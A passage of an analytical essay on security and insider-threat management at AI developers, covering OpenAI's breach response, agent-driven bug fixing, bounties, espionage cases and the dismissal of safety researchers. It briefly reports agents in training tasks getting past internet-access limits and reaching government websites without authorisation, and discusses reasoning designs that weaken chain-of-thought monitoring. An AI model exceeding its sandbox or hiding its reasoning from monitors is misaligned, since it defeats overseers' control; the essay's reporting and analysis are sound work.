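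A second flaw, in OpenAI's login system, let the researchers get from the forum to employees' accounts. As proof, they suggested a harmless edit to a file in the repository, and said they stopped once they realised they could reach sensitive data. OpenAI's review found only "limited reads" of information about the private repository and of code changes. According to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026), the operation took less than three days, a few hours of human work and under $3,000 in model usage fees.

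Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* reports that OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours by restricting what a forum login could do and cancelling the affected logins and sessions. Most researchers would not have noticed, except perhaps when they had to log in again. A company can fix some serious weaknesses with almost no disruption to staff, and it should look for those first if it has little goodwill among its employees.

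### A quarter of the production engineers

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company carried out a serious security audit after the two incidents. He told a quarter of its production engineers, "Sorry, all your projects are on hold. You are now defending." Some later reports changed the details. India TV News' *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws* refers to product engineers rather than production engineers. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* says the company asked developers to set aside some time, whereas Brockman's own words, as quoted by Mint, describe a complete change of job.

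One of Reuters' sources said that Thibault Sottiaux, an executive involved in developing products, led the effort, according to Mediafax. Engineers often skip security work because the person in charge of the product wants it finished on time, so it may have helped that a product executive was in charge of the security work.

OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes an internal "code red", a sprint involving more than 250 people from the company's security, product and research groups. They covered more than 100 service areas, and the work took priority over everything except critical business operations. The reassigned engineers may have been many of these people, but OpenAI does not explain how the two groups overlap.

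On the first day, the teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues, before they had finished listing the company's systems and while colleagues were still gathering earlier findings into a single backlog. Some of the 53 were therefore probably known problems that no one had found time to fix. If so, a better method of finding flaws would not have helped with those, because OpenAI had been short of people with permission to drop their other work and fix them.

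The number is a poor measure of how much safer the company became, because OpenAI gives no total for the sprint and doesn't describe the 53 issues, which could range from a forgotten permission to a serious hole. Later checks also showed that some fixes were in the code but hadn't yet reached all the running systems, so attackers may still be able to exploit an issue for a while after a team has closed it.

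The order had a clear advantage over a reminder because it suspended the engineers' other targets, whereas office workers in the earlier studies had to fit security around targets that did not allow for it. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* recommends the same approach to other companies. It tells leaders to pause lower-priority work, pay for a temporary surge, and name an executive sponsor and a delivery lead who remove obstacles. Its sample plan lasts six weeks.

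But people who follow an order may not agree with it. Brockman's apology acknowledged that the engineers were giving something up, but he did not say how they reacted. They also had to return to their old projects, possibly with the same deadlines. OpenAI would have to ask them afterwards whether the sprint had won them over, and see whether they keep fixing security problems once doing so takes time from their other work again.

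### What AI agents can take off people's hands

Brockman argues that AI agents should do most of the tedious security work so that people can concentrate on judgement. He says almost all of OpenAI's new security alerts already go to an AI system before a person looks at them, and that people remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest impact.

OpenAI's results from the sprint are better evidence for this than the scan of his personal website. Its agents identified 37 percent of findings as duplicates. They reproduced 19.5 percent in a running copy of the affected system, and the false alarm rate after this test was 0.81 percent. If both shares refer to the same pool, a batch of 1,000 reports would include 370 duplicates and 195 reproduced problems. An engineer who received only those 195 would have far less to read and much more reason to take each one seriously.

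Agents also wrote all the fixes, of which OpenAI later had to withdraw 0.53 percent. The company started with small batches that people checked, and removed manual steps as the results improved. It also stopped sending findings to teams for a time, until the agents got better at recognising duplicates. This pause probably helped a lot to keep engineers patient, because they would have learned to ignore a system that sent them many repeated reports.

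These are OpenAI's own figures for a method it promotes to its customers, and it gives percentages without the number of findings. A finding that an agent fails to reproduce may still be real. OpenAI had trouble at first telling a false report from a test that could not run properly, so some of the other 80 percent may need attention.

Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Cyber Defenders Need to Move at ‘Turbo Speed’* objects that finding flaws faster does not shorten the work of confirming and fixing them. OpenAI's agents also do much of that work, which weakens the objection, but people still review the important changes. The playbook cites Ramp, a company whose agents fixed about 100 issues in six days, with people reviewing the changes. If each review took 20 minutes, which is a guess, engineers would have spent about 33 hours reviewing.

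Security requires more of staff than finding and fixing faults. The first two rows of the table describe work that OpenAI's agents already do, and the other three describe possibilities.

| Burden on staff | What an agent could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting reports of flaws | Merge duplicates and test whether a flaw is real | Unclear cases |
| Fixing flaws | Write a fix and test it | Review of important changes |
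| Getting access approved | Check the request and collect the background | Another person's decision, and the wait for it |
| Working in isolation | Build safe tools for blocked tasks | Less freedom to download and connect |
| Keeping secrets from colleagues | Mark sensitive details in a document | Not knowing what other teams know |

Approvals are hard to automate because their purpose is to involve a second person. If an agent could approve copying the weights by itself, a thief would have one fewer person to fool and might be able to practise on the agent first. An agent is more useful for preparing the case that a human approver reads. If that cuts the approver's reading time from five minutes to one, the rule becomes easier to follow and still requires two people.

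Agents can make secrecy harder to maintain. An agent is more helpful when it can read more, but anyone who takes over an employee's account can ask it the same questions. The Hacktron researchers used ChatGPT to read files in OpenAI's repository. A company that divides its secrets between teams has to divide its agents' access in the same way, so each agent has access to less of the rest of the company's work.

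The same technology also causes much of the new burden. OpenAI introduced the stricter sandboxes, the network limits and the 20 percent monitoring overhead because its models had become able to attack computer systems. An engineer may spend less time sorting bug reports while a researcher on another team waits for an isolated environment. Brockman wants to keep least privilege and network isolation, so he does not claim that agents will make access limits unnecessary. His case is strong for routine maintenance but weak for the restrictions that researchers dislike most.

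### Outside testers and higher bounties

On 2 November OpenAI announced plans for another sprint. Researchers from Cathedral, the startup that had recently broken into Anthropic's internal systems, would use OpenAI's models to test its defences alongside its own teams. Mediafax reports that the announcement came after Reuters had asked the company about its investigation of OpenAI's security. Publicity may have influenced the timing, but the test could still be useful.

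Outside testers can say things that employees might hesitate to say about a colleague's system. Working next to the staff also makes it easier to explain a weakness and agree on a fix that people can use. Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive, praised OpenAI for "setting an important example", but Cathedral is OpenAI's partner, so praise was to be expected.

OpenAI also raised its bug bounties, which it pays to outsiders who report flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the midpoints of the payment ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000.

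The advertised maximum of $171,925 overstates how much OpenAI has raised its top reward. OpenAI had already raised the limit from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* (2025), and the rest comes from bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains that the payment is multiplied by 1.30 for a vulnerability in a recently launched feature and by 1.15 for a high-quality report. The highest loyalty level must multiply it by another 1.15 to reach the advertised maximum.

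Hacktron had received $6,500 for its route into the company's code. According to InfoCity, the payment covered only the login flaw, because the forum software was outside the bounty programme. Higher bounties do not correct this kind of gap. Attackers use whichever route works, but a programme that pays for flaws only in some systems gives honest researchers little reason to examine the others, where an intruder might get in. OpenAI promised to top up bounties awarded in the 30 days before its announcement, but Hacktron's payment was public by September and so fell outside that period.

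Bounties, unlike the chocolates that failed to increase phishing reports in the Swiss trial, reward outsiders for skilled work they could sell elsewhere. They don't directly reward an employee who spends a month removing the same kind of flaw. OpenAI could similarly recognize that employee's work in a performance review, especially after telling a quarter of its production engineers to put their own projects aside.

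### Whether the urgency lasts

The August measures did not end OpenAI's problems. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it later said had put it at a serious competitive disadvantage. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* links the pause to new incidents. In one, an agent in a training task reached a public chatbot through a gap in the limits on its internet access. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites. It was unclear whether the pause had ended by the time Altman and Brockman cited it in a call for common safety standards.

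A second pause so soon after the first could convince some staff that the danger was real and that the company was prepared to lose time over it again. Others could doubt that the next set of rules is worth the trouble, since weeks of disruption in August did not prevent another failure in September. The company can influence which view prevails by telling its researchers exactly which control failed and which of the August controls worked.

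Its leaders have at least been consistent about the reasons. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports Altman's explanation that the company had promised to step in if its models' abilities outpaced its ability to keep them safe. Mia Glaese, whom Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* identifies as head of research, said OpenAI would meet higher standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development". A research leader's statement matters because researchers are the people who lose time. But Altman and Glaese were both speaking publicly after an embarrassing attack, when it would have been hard to say anything else.

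A crisis probably makes people accept a burden for weeks rather than years. Everyone at OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack in August, but new employees will not remember it, and the engineers who stopped their projects have products to finish. Serious violations continued at Los Alamos even during its stand-down, when the reasons for caution were obvious.

Security engineering can outlast the alarm that prompted it. A sandbox still isolates jobs, and a repaired login system still works, after people have stopped worrying. OpenAI's agents also record what they learn about each system in shared files, so the next team doesn't have to start again. The best use of a crisis may therefore be to build protections that would never be approved in a normal month, and to make them run fast enough that no one wants to remove them later.

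Competition will test this. Altman and Brockman want common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind, but Webtekno notes that they proposed no way to enforce them. Without one, OpenAI's managers will again have to choose between a release date and a slower, safer experiment. The playbook suggests measuring how many systems the agents can test, how good their findings are, where work gets stuck, whether fixes hold and how much effort the process takes. It does not suggest measuring how long other people's research has to wait, although such delays would lead a researcher under pressure to look for a way around the new sandbox.

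## Suspected insiders: vetting, monitoring and dismissal

Sandboxes and egress limits apply to everyone who works with a model. Under an insider-threat programme, the company also vets individual employees, monitors their activity and investigates the ones it suspects. If it investigates too slowly, a thief has time to leave the country, but if it acts on weak evidence, honest colleagues may become afraid to report a mistake or talk to an outside expert.

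Two criminal cases in San Francisco provide unusual detail about suspected insiders. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, but a judge later overturned the espionage convictions. In October prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, with illegally intercepting conversations, but he has not stood trial.

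### How Google missed and then caught Ding

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains AI models, so he had a legitimate reason to read confidential designs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The files described chips and software rather than model weights. He did not tell Google that he had received emails in June 2022 about an offer to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, or that by May 2023 he had founded his own company in China.

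Google already had many of the controls that security specialists recommend. It logged file transfers, limited sensitive files to people whose jobs involved them, and restricted network access for staff travelling to China. Software alerted the security team if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another. Ding signed the code of conduct on his second day. New employees took a course on privacy and information security and repeated it periodically, and people on sensitive projects often had extra training.

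| Control or person | What happened, according to the indictment |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of file transfers | Google missed more than 1,000 files in 2022 and 2023, but noticed new uploads in December 2023 |
| Signed statement | Ding declared that he had destroyed all his copies |
| Badge records | They placed him in his American office on three days when he was in China |
| A colleague | Scanned Ding's badge because he had asked |
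| Entrance cameras | Investigators found the badge scans in the footage about three weeks later |
| Ding's pitch to investors in Beijing | Google learned of it after five weeks, cut off his access and then found the old uploads |

A Google investigator spoke to Ding within six days of the December uploads. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his own work and had no plans to leave. He then signed a statement that he had no copies left, and kept his network access for another three weeks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes evidence at trial that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. He must therefore have downloaded them after signing the statement.

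If Google had searched the logs of his earlier activity when it interviewed him, it would probably have found the first year of uploads, but it did that search only after it heard about his company. Checking old logs takes an investigator some time but does not interrupt the employee's work, so a company could do it whenever someone moves confidential files to a personal account. Most people who move files this way probably have an innocent explanation, and the logs can help confirm it.

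The colleague who scanned the badge was an intern, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Interns can't easily refuse a small favour to an experienced engineer, and this one may have thought it no worse than lending a login. Security training could explain that badge records help to detect stolen accounts, and tell junior staff whom to ask when a request seems odd. Ding knew the rules, so training probably wouldn't have changed his mind, but it might have helped the intern.

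In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding's seven convictions for trade-secret theft remained, each with a maximum sentence of ten years. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison, rejecting the defence's argument that the publicity alone would deter others. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

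Ding's lawyers argued that Google and the prosecutors were turning company rules into criminal law. "You can be a bad employee", one of them told the jury. "That is not a crime" (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). The jury convicted him, but most breaches of a company's secrecy rules never reach a court, so the company itself decides what happened and whom to punish.

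### The recording device at OpenAI

Prosecutors allege that Alfozan hid a small recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 28 September 2026. OpenAI's security team found it two days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). The company said it used AI to identify the employee responsible. OpenAI dismissed him and contacted the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October.

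The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* notes that the complaint does not accuse him of spying. Prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to help his own business, a foreign government or both. They cited his frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors also said he had a one-way ticket for a flight to Riyadh leaving three days after his arrest, and that his phone held photographs of electronic equipment in other OpenAI meeting rooms.

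Alfozan's lawyer denies that he was working for a foreign power. The judge first kept him in custody but in November agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) relays CNBC's account of the defence motion, in which his lawyers wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not over.

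OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Limits on file access would not have stopped a recorder in a meeting room, which could pick up plans and techniques that never pass through a protected server. OpenAI found the device within days, whereas Google took 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads. This comparison makes OpenAI look better than it should, because an unfamiliar object in a room is easier to recognise than an unauthorised copy among an engineer's ordinary file transfers.

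Prosecutors also say that Alfozan used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers, NDTV reports. Such searches are hard to judge at the time. An employee from Saudi Arabia might just be curious about the company's plans there, and flagging only Saudi employees' searches would make their origin a ground for suspicion. It would be fairer to alert the security team whenever anyone repeatedly searches for executives' meetings unrelated to their own job.

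Smaller companies may be less prepared for insider threats. In March 2024 John Carlin, a lawyer and former Justice Department official, told Axios that some of the AI start-ups he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all" (*Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*, 2024). He recommended that companies list their confidential data and everyone with access to it, and said that local FBI offices would brief AI companies on insider threats. A briefing that included Ding's case could teach staff to recognise an undisclosed second job or a request to scan someone else's badge.

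### Vetting a workforce from many countries

Ding is a Chinese national and Alfozan is a Saudi, so some officials may conclude that AI companies should keep foreign employees away from their best models. The US government tried something similar in June 2026.

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need an export licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order covered foreign people inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide and stopped its foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the order on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

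As an invented example, suppose such an order affects 800 of a company's 2,000 employees, and losing the newest models cuts their output by a quarter. Over roughly 12 working days, the company would lose about 2,400 days of work, or about ten years of one person's time. The other 1,200 employees would lose time too. They could not paste a model's answer into a document the whole team reads, and someone would have to take over any test a foreign colleague had been running.

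The order also would not have covered either of the accused men. American export rules normally do not count permanent residents as foreign persons. Ding became a permanent resident of the United States in 2021, before the thefts began. Alfozan received his green card in 2020 and had lived in the country for 15 years, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. A rule based on immigration status can therefore burden hundreds of honest employees without covering the people who prompted the concern.

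Unlike an egress limit, it also shuts out people who have done nothing wrong. A researcher who loses access because of their passport cannot regain it by following the rules. They may look for a job in another country, and colleagues who had planned to move to the United States may decide not to come. Administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after companies objected. Foreign staff still don't know whether the government will impose a similar order on the next model.

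*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that the government publish a clear, risk-based framework for vetting foreign staff who need sensitive access. The main concern is people who work with unreleased models, weights, source code or safety evaluations. An evaluation can itself be sensitive, because testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons may reveal controlled information to the person running the test.

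A company could apply the same idea to everyone with that access, whatever their nationality. If 150 of the 2,000 employees in the example could reach the weights or the most sensitive tests, it would vet 150 people rather than 800. It would also vet American citizens, who sometimes spy for other countries, as Ana Montes did for Cuba. Because the extra checks would come with the job, they would be easier to defend to the people who undergo them.

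Private background checks may find little about someone's life abroad. A week before the export order, a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their models, including with personnel vetting. Intelligence agencies may recognise a recruiter or front company that an employer does not know. They may also be unable to explain a refusal, which leaves an innocent candidate with no way to correct a mistake, such as confusion with someone of the same name.

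Vetting also takes time. If a company hires 100 people a year for sensitive jobs and each check takes three months, about 25 people will be waiting at any moment. They could start on less sensitive projects, but a company that needs them urgently will be tempted to give them access before their checks are done. Paying for faster checks would be safer than letting managers waive them.

Even a thorough background check covers a person only up to the day it ends. Ding began copying files three years after Google hired him. Repeat checks would have had a better chance of finding his companies, particularly if they covered outside business interests. They would be less likely to reveal that a foreign government has started to threaten an employee's relatives. The employee may be afraid to tell the company if they could lose their job or visa as a result, so the security team should promise in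 advance to help people who report threats.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's security team called in three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company fired them a week later. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

A dispute about how future models should be designed lay behind the dismissals. Many current models write out their reasoning step by step in a "chain of thought", which people can check for signs of bad behaviour. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper that argued for preserving this visibility. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing more opaque designs that could reason for longer while writing less down.

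Balesni wrote a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He says he discussed it with a member of OpenAI's board and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company was investigating a leak. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' conversations with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential material.

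Some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to disappear. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited this as a reason for dismissing them. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, and he has a point, since someone who steals a phone cannot read messages already deleted from it. But an innocent employee also cannot use deleted messages to show what they wrote.

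Korbak had an approved way to reach Greenblatt. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, had hired Greenblatt to help examine the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had named Korbak to the team working with METR, and the two men also communicated on the company's internal Slack, which makes it harder to see why they needed Signal. The researchers wrote that Korbak had spoken to outside evaluators to build trust, and believed he was acting within the company's rules.

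The researchers set out their objections in an open letter to OpenAI's board and several of its safety bodies. The company replied on 9 October, and Financial Express printed the reply in full.

| Disputed point | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of secrets | They broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" | They never shared confidential information outside the company |
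| Clarity of the case | It found a serious breach of trust beyond what their letter described | They received no written explanation of what they had mishandled |
| Safety concerns | It has never dismissed anyone for raising them | Colleagues are now afraid to speak and unsure what the rules allow |

Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. Nearly a year before her dismissal, when she no longer needed the access, she asked IT to remove it, but nobody did. On her phone, the executive's messages appeared among her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by mistake, told the executive immediately and again asked IT to remove her access. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

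If Wang's account is complete, OpenAI could have prevented the incident by letting the permission expire, as Anthropic does with access to its weights. Dismissing her would also conflict with OpenAI's assurance that it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. If OpenAI has other evidence against her, that criticism may be unfair. The company says it generally keeps individual employment matters private, so outsiders and most of her former colleagues cannot judge.

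### Does enforcement silence people?

Korbak said former colleagues had told the three that they were "afraid to talk to third parties now" and to raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the statement is second-hand. Nobody has published a survey or a count of concerns raised before and after the dismissals. But staff would have good reason to be cautious, because they could lose a lot of money over a conversation that might improve someone else's safety test. CBS News reported that Alfozan's equity grant when he joined OpenAI was $2.2 million. For an engineer with a grant of that size and no vested shares, even a 1 percent chance of dismissal means an expected loss of $22,000.

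The fear would be greatest where employees are least sure what they may discuss. An employee who knows that a topic is forbidden can still discuss everything else. But if the employee knows only that three colleagues lost their jobs after talking to outsiders, the safest choice is to avoid such conversations altogether. The company then loses conversations it would have approved of, and the assessors lose people who could tell them what to examine.

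OpenAI still has a strong argument for enforcing secrecy. Egress limits can't stop employees from describing a model's design to an outsider, so the company depends on them to keep their word. If it ignored breaches by researchers with good motives, other employees could reasonably ask why the rule still applied to them. Courts also expect a company to take reasonable measures to protect anything it claims as a trade secret, and an unenforced rule is poor evidence that it has done so.

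Google's experience with Ding supports a firm response too. An investigator who always believes the employee will sometimes be badly wrong.

Who the three were does not prove that OpenAI was punishing critics. Safety researchers talk to outside safety groups more than most colleagues do, so OpenAI would question many of them in an honest search for a leak to one of those groups. Mint reports that the company also interviewed others. But OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over a document after he complained about security, and staff who remember that will be less willing to assume that the company is acting in good faith. It would help to know how OpenAI treated employees who used Signal for similar work but had not criticised the company.

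Enforcement probably deters both leaks and legitimate conversations, and how much it deters each depends on how well people know the rules beforehand. If OpenAI had told staff in writing not to use Signal with outside assessors, it would have had a much better case for disciplining anyone who did. It would still have needed better evidence than disappearing messages to conclude that someone had leaked a secret.

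### Rules for talking to outside assessors

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. The rules would need to name the auditors, the subjects staff may discuss with them and the channels they may use. They should also name a contact who can answer questions about unclear cases within hours, because an auditor with a few weeks on site can't wait days for each reply. Any promise of blame-free reporting should also cover mistakes staff make with auditors.

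Anthropic adopted part of this approach in October 2026. It agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools. It told its own employees to share information with METR, except for certain categories. One is model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak.

This makes sharing the default, so researchers need to remember only a short list of exceptions and do not have to ask permission for each conversation. METR can also learn things that nobody thought to put in a formal report, such as which tests the staff distrust.

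But Korbak, Balesni and Wang were worried specifically about architecture. If a new design caused a model to write down less of its reasoning, an Anthropic researcher could probably tell METR that monitoring had become less reliable, but not describe the design change responsible. METR could measure the decline in this model and still be unable to judge whether Anthropic had accepted it deliberately, or whether the next version would be worse.

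Anthropic could let two or three METR assessors study the design in a closed room and report only whether it makes the model harder to monitor. Any of them could leak the design, so Anthropic would have to trust them as much as its own senior staff. An option with less risk of a leak is for Anthropic to answer a fixed set of questions about each new design, such as whether it moves reasoning out of the readable text. A false answer would be a clear breach, but METR couldn't detect it without seeing the design.

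Assessors who are given access may still not be free to publish what they find. OpenAI ran a pilot that placed METR and Redwood Research researchers inside the company to examine its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings. Some redactions may be necessary to protect secrets, but a company could also use them to hide an embarrassing result. The two sides could agree in advance that an independent person will review disputed redactions, and that the published report will at least show how much was removed.

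Staff need a protected way to raise a concern that involves a secret, since otherwise they have to choose between keeping quiet and breaking the rules. The channel should reach someone outside their line of management who is allowed to see the confidential details, such as a board committee with its own lawyer. The team that investigates leaks should have no access to the channel, because if it can find out who has complained, employees will assume that complaining makes them suspects.

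Phone searches make that separation difficult. A personal phone may hold private messages to a lawyer or to a colleague who is thinking of reporting a problem, and an employee who could lose their job is hardly free to refuse a search. A company could hire an outside examiner to look only for messages with a named person between certain dates, and to hand over only those that concern the suspected leak. This would be slower and more expensive than having the security team search the phone. But few investigations need personal phones, and a careful search also helps the company answer accusations that it was looking for critics.

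Before dismissing someone for mishandling information, the company could also give them a written statement of the rule and the evidence, with secret details removed, and a few days to respond. It can suspend their access meanwhile, which Google failed to do with Ding. An independent reviewer could then check whether the rule existed at the time and whether others who broke it had received the same punishment. The company could share that finding with its staff without revealing the secret or reopening the argument in public.
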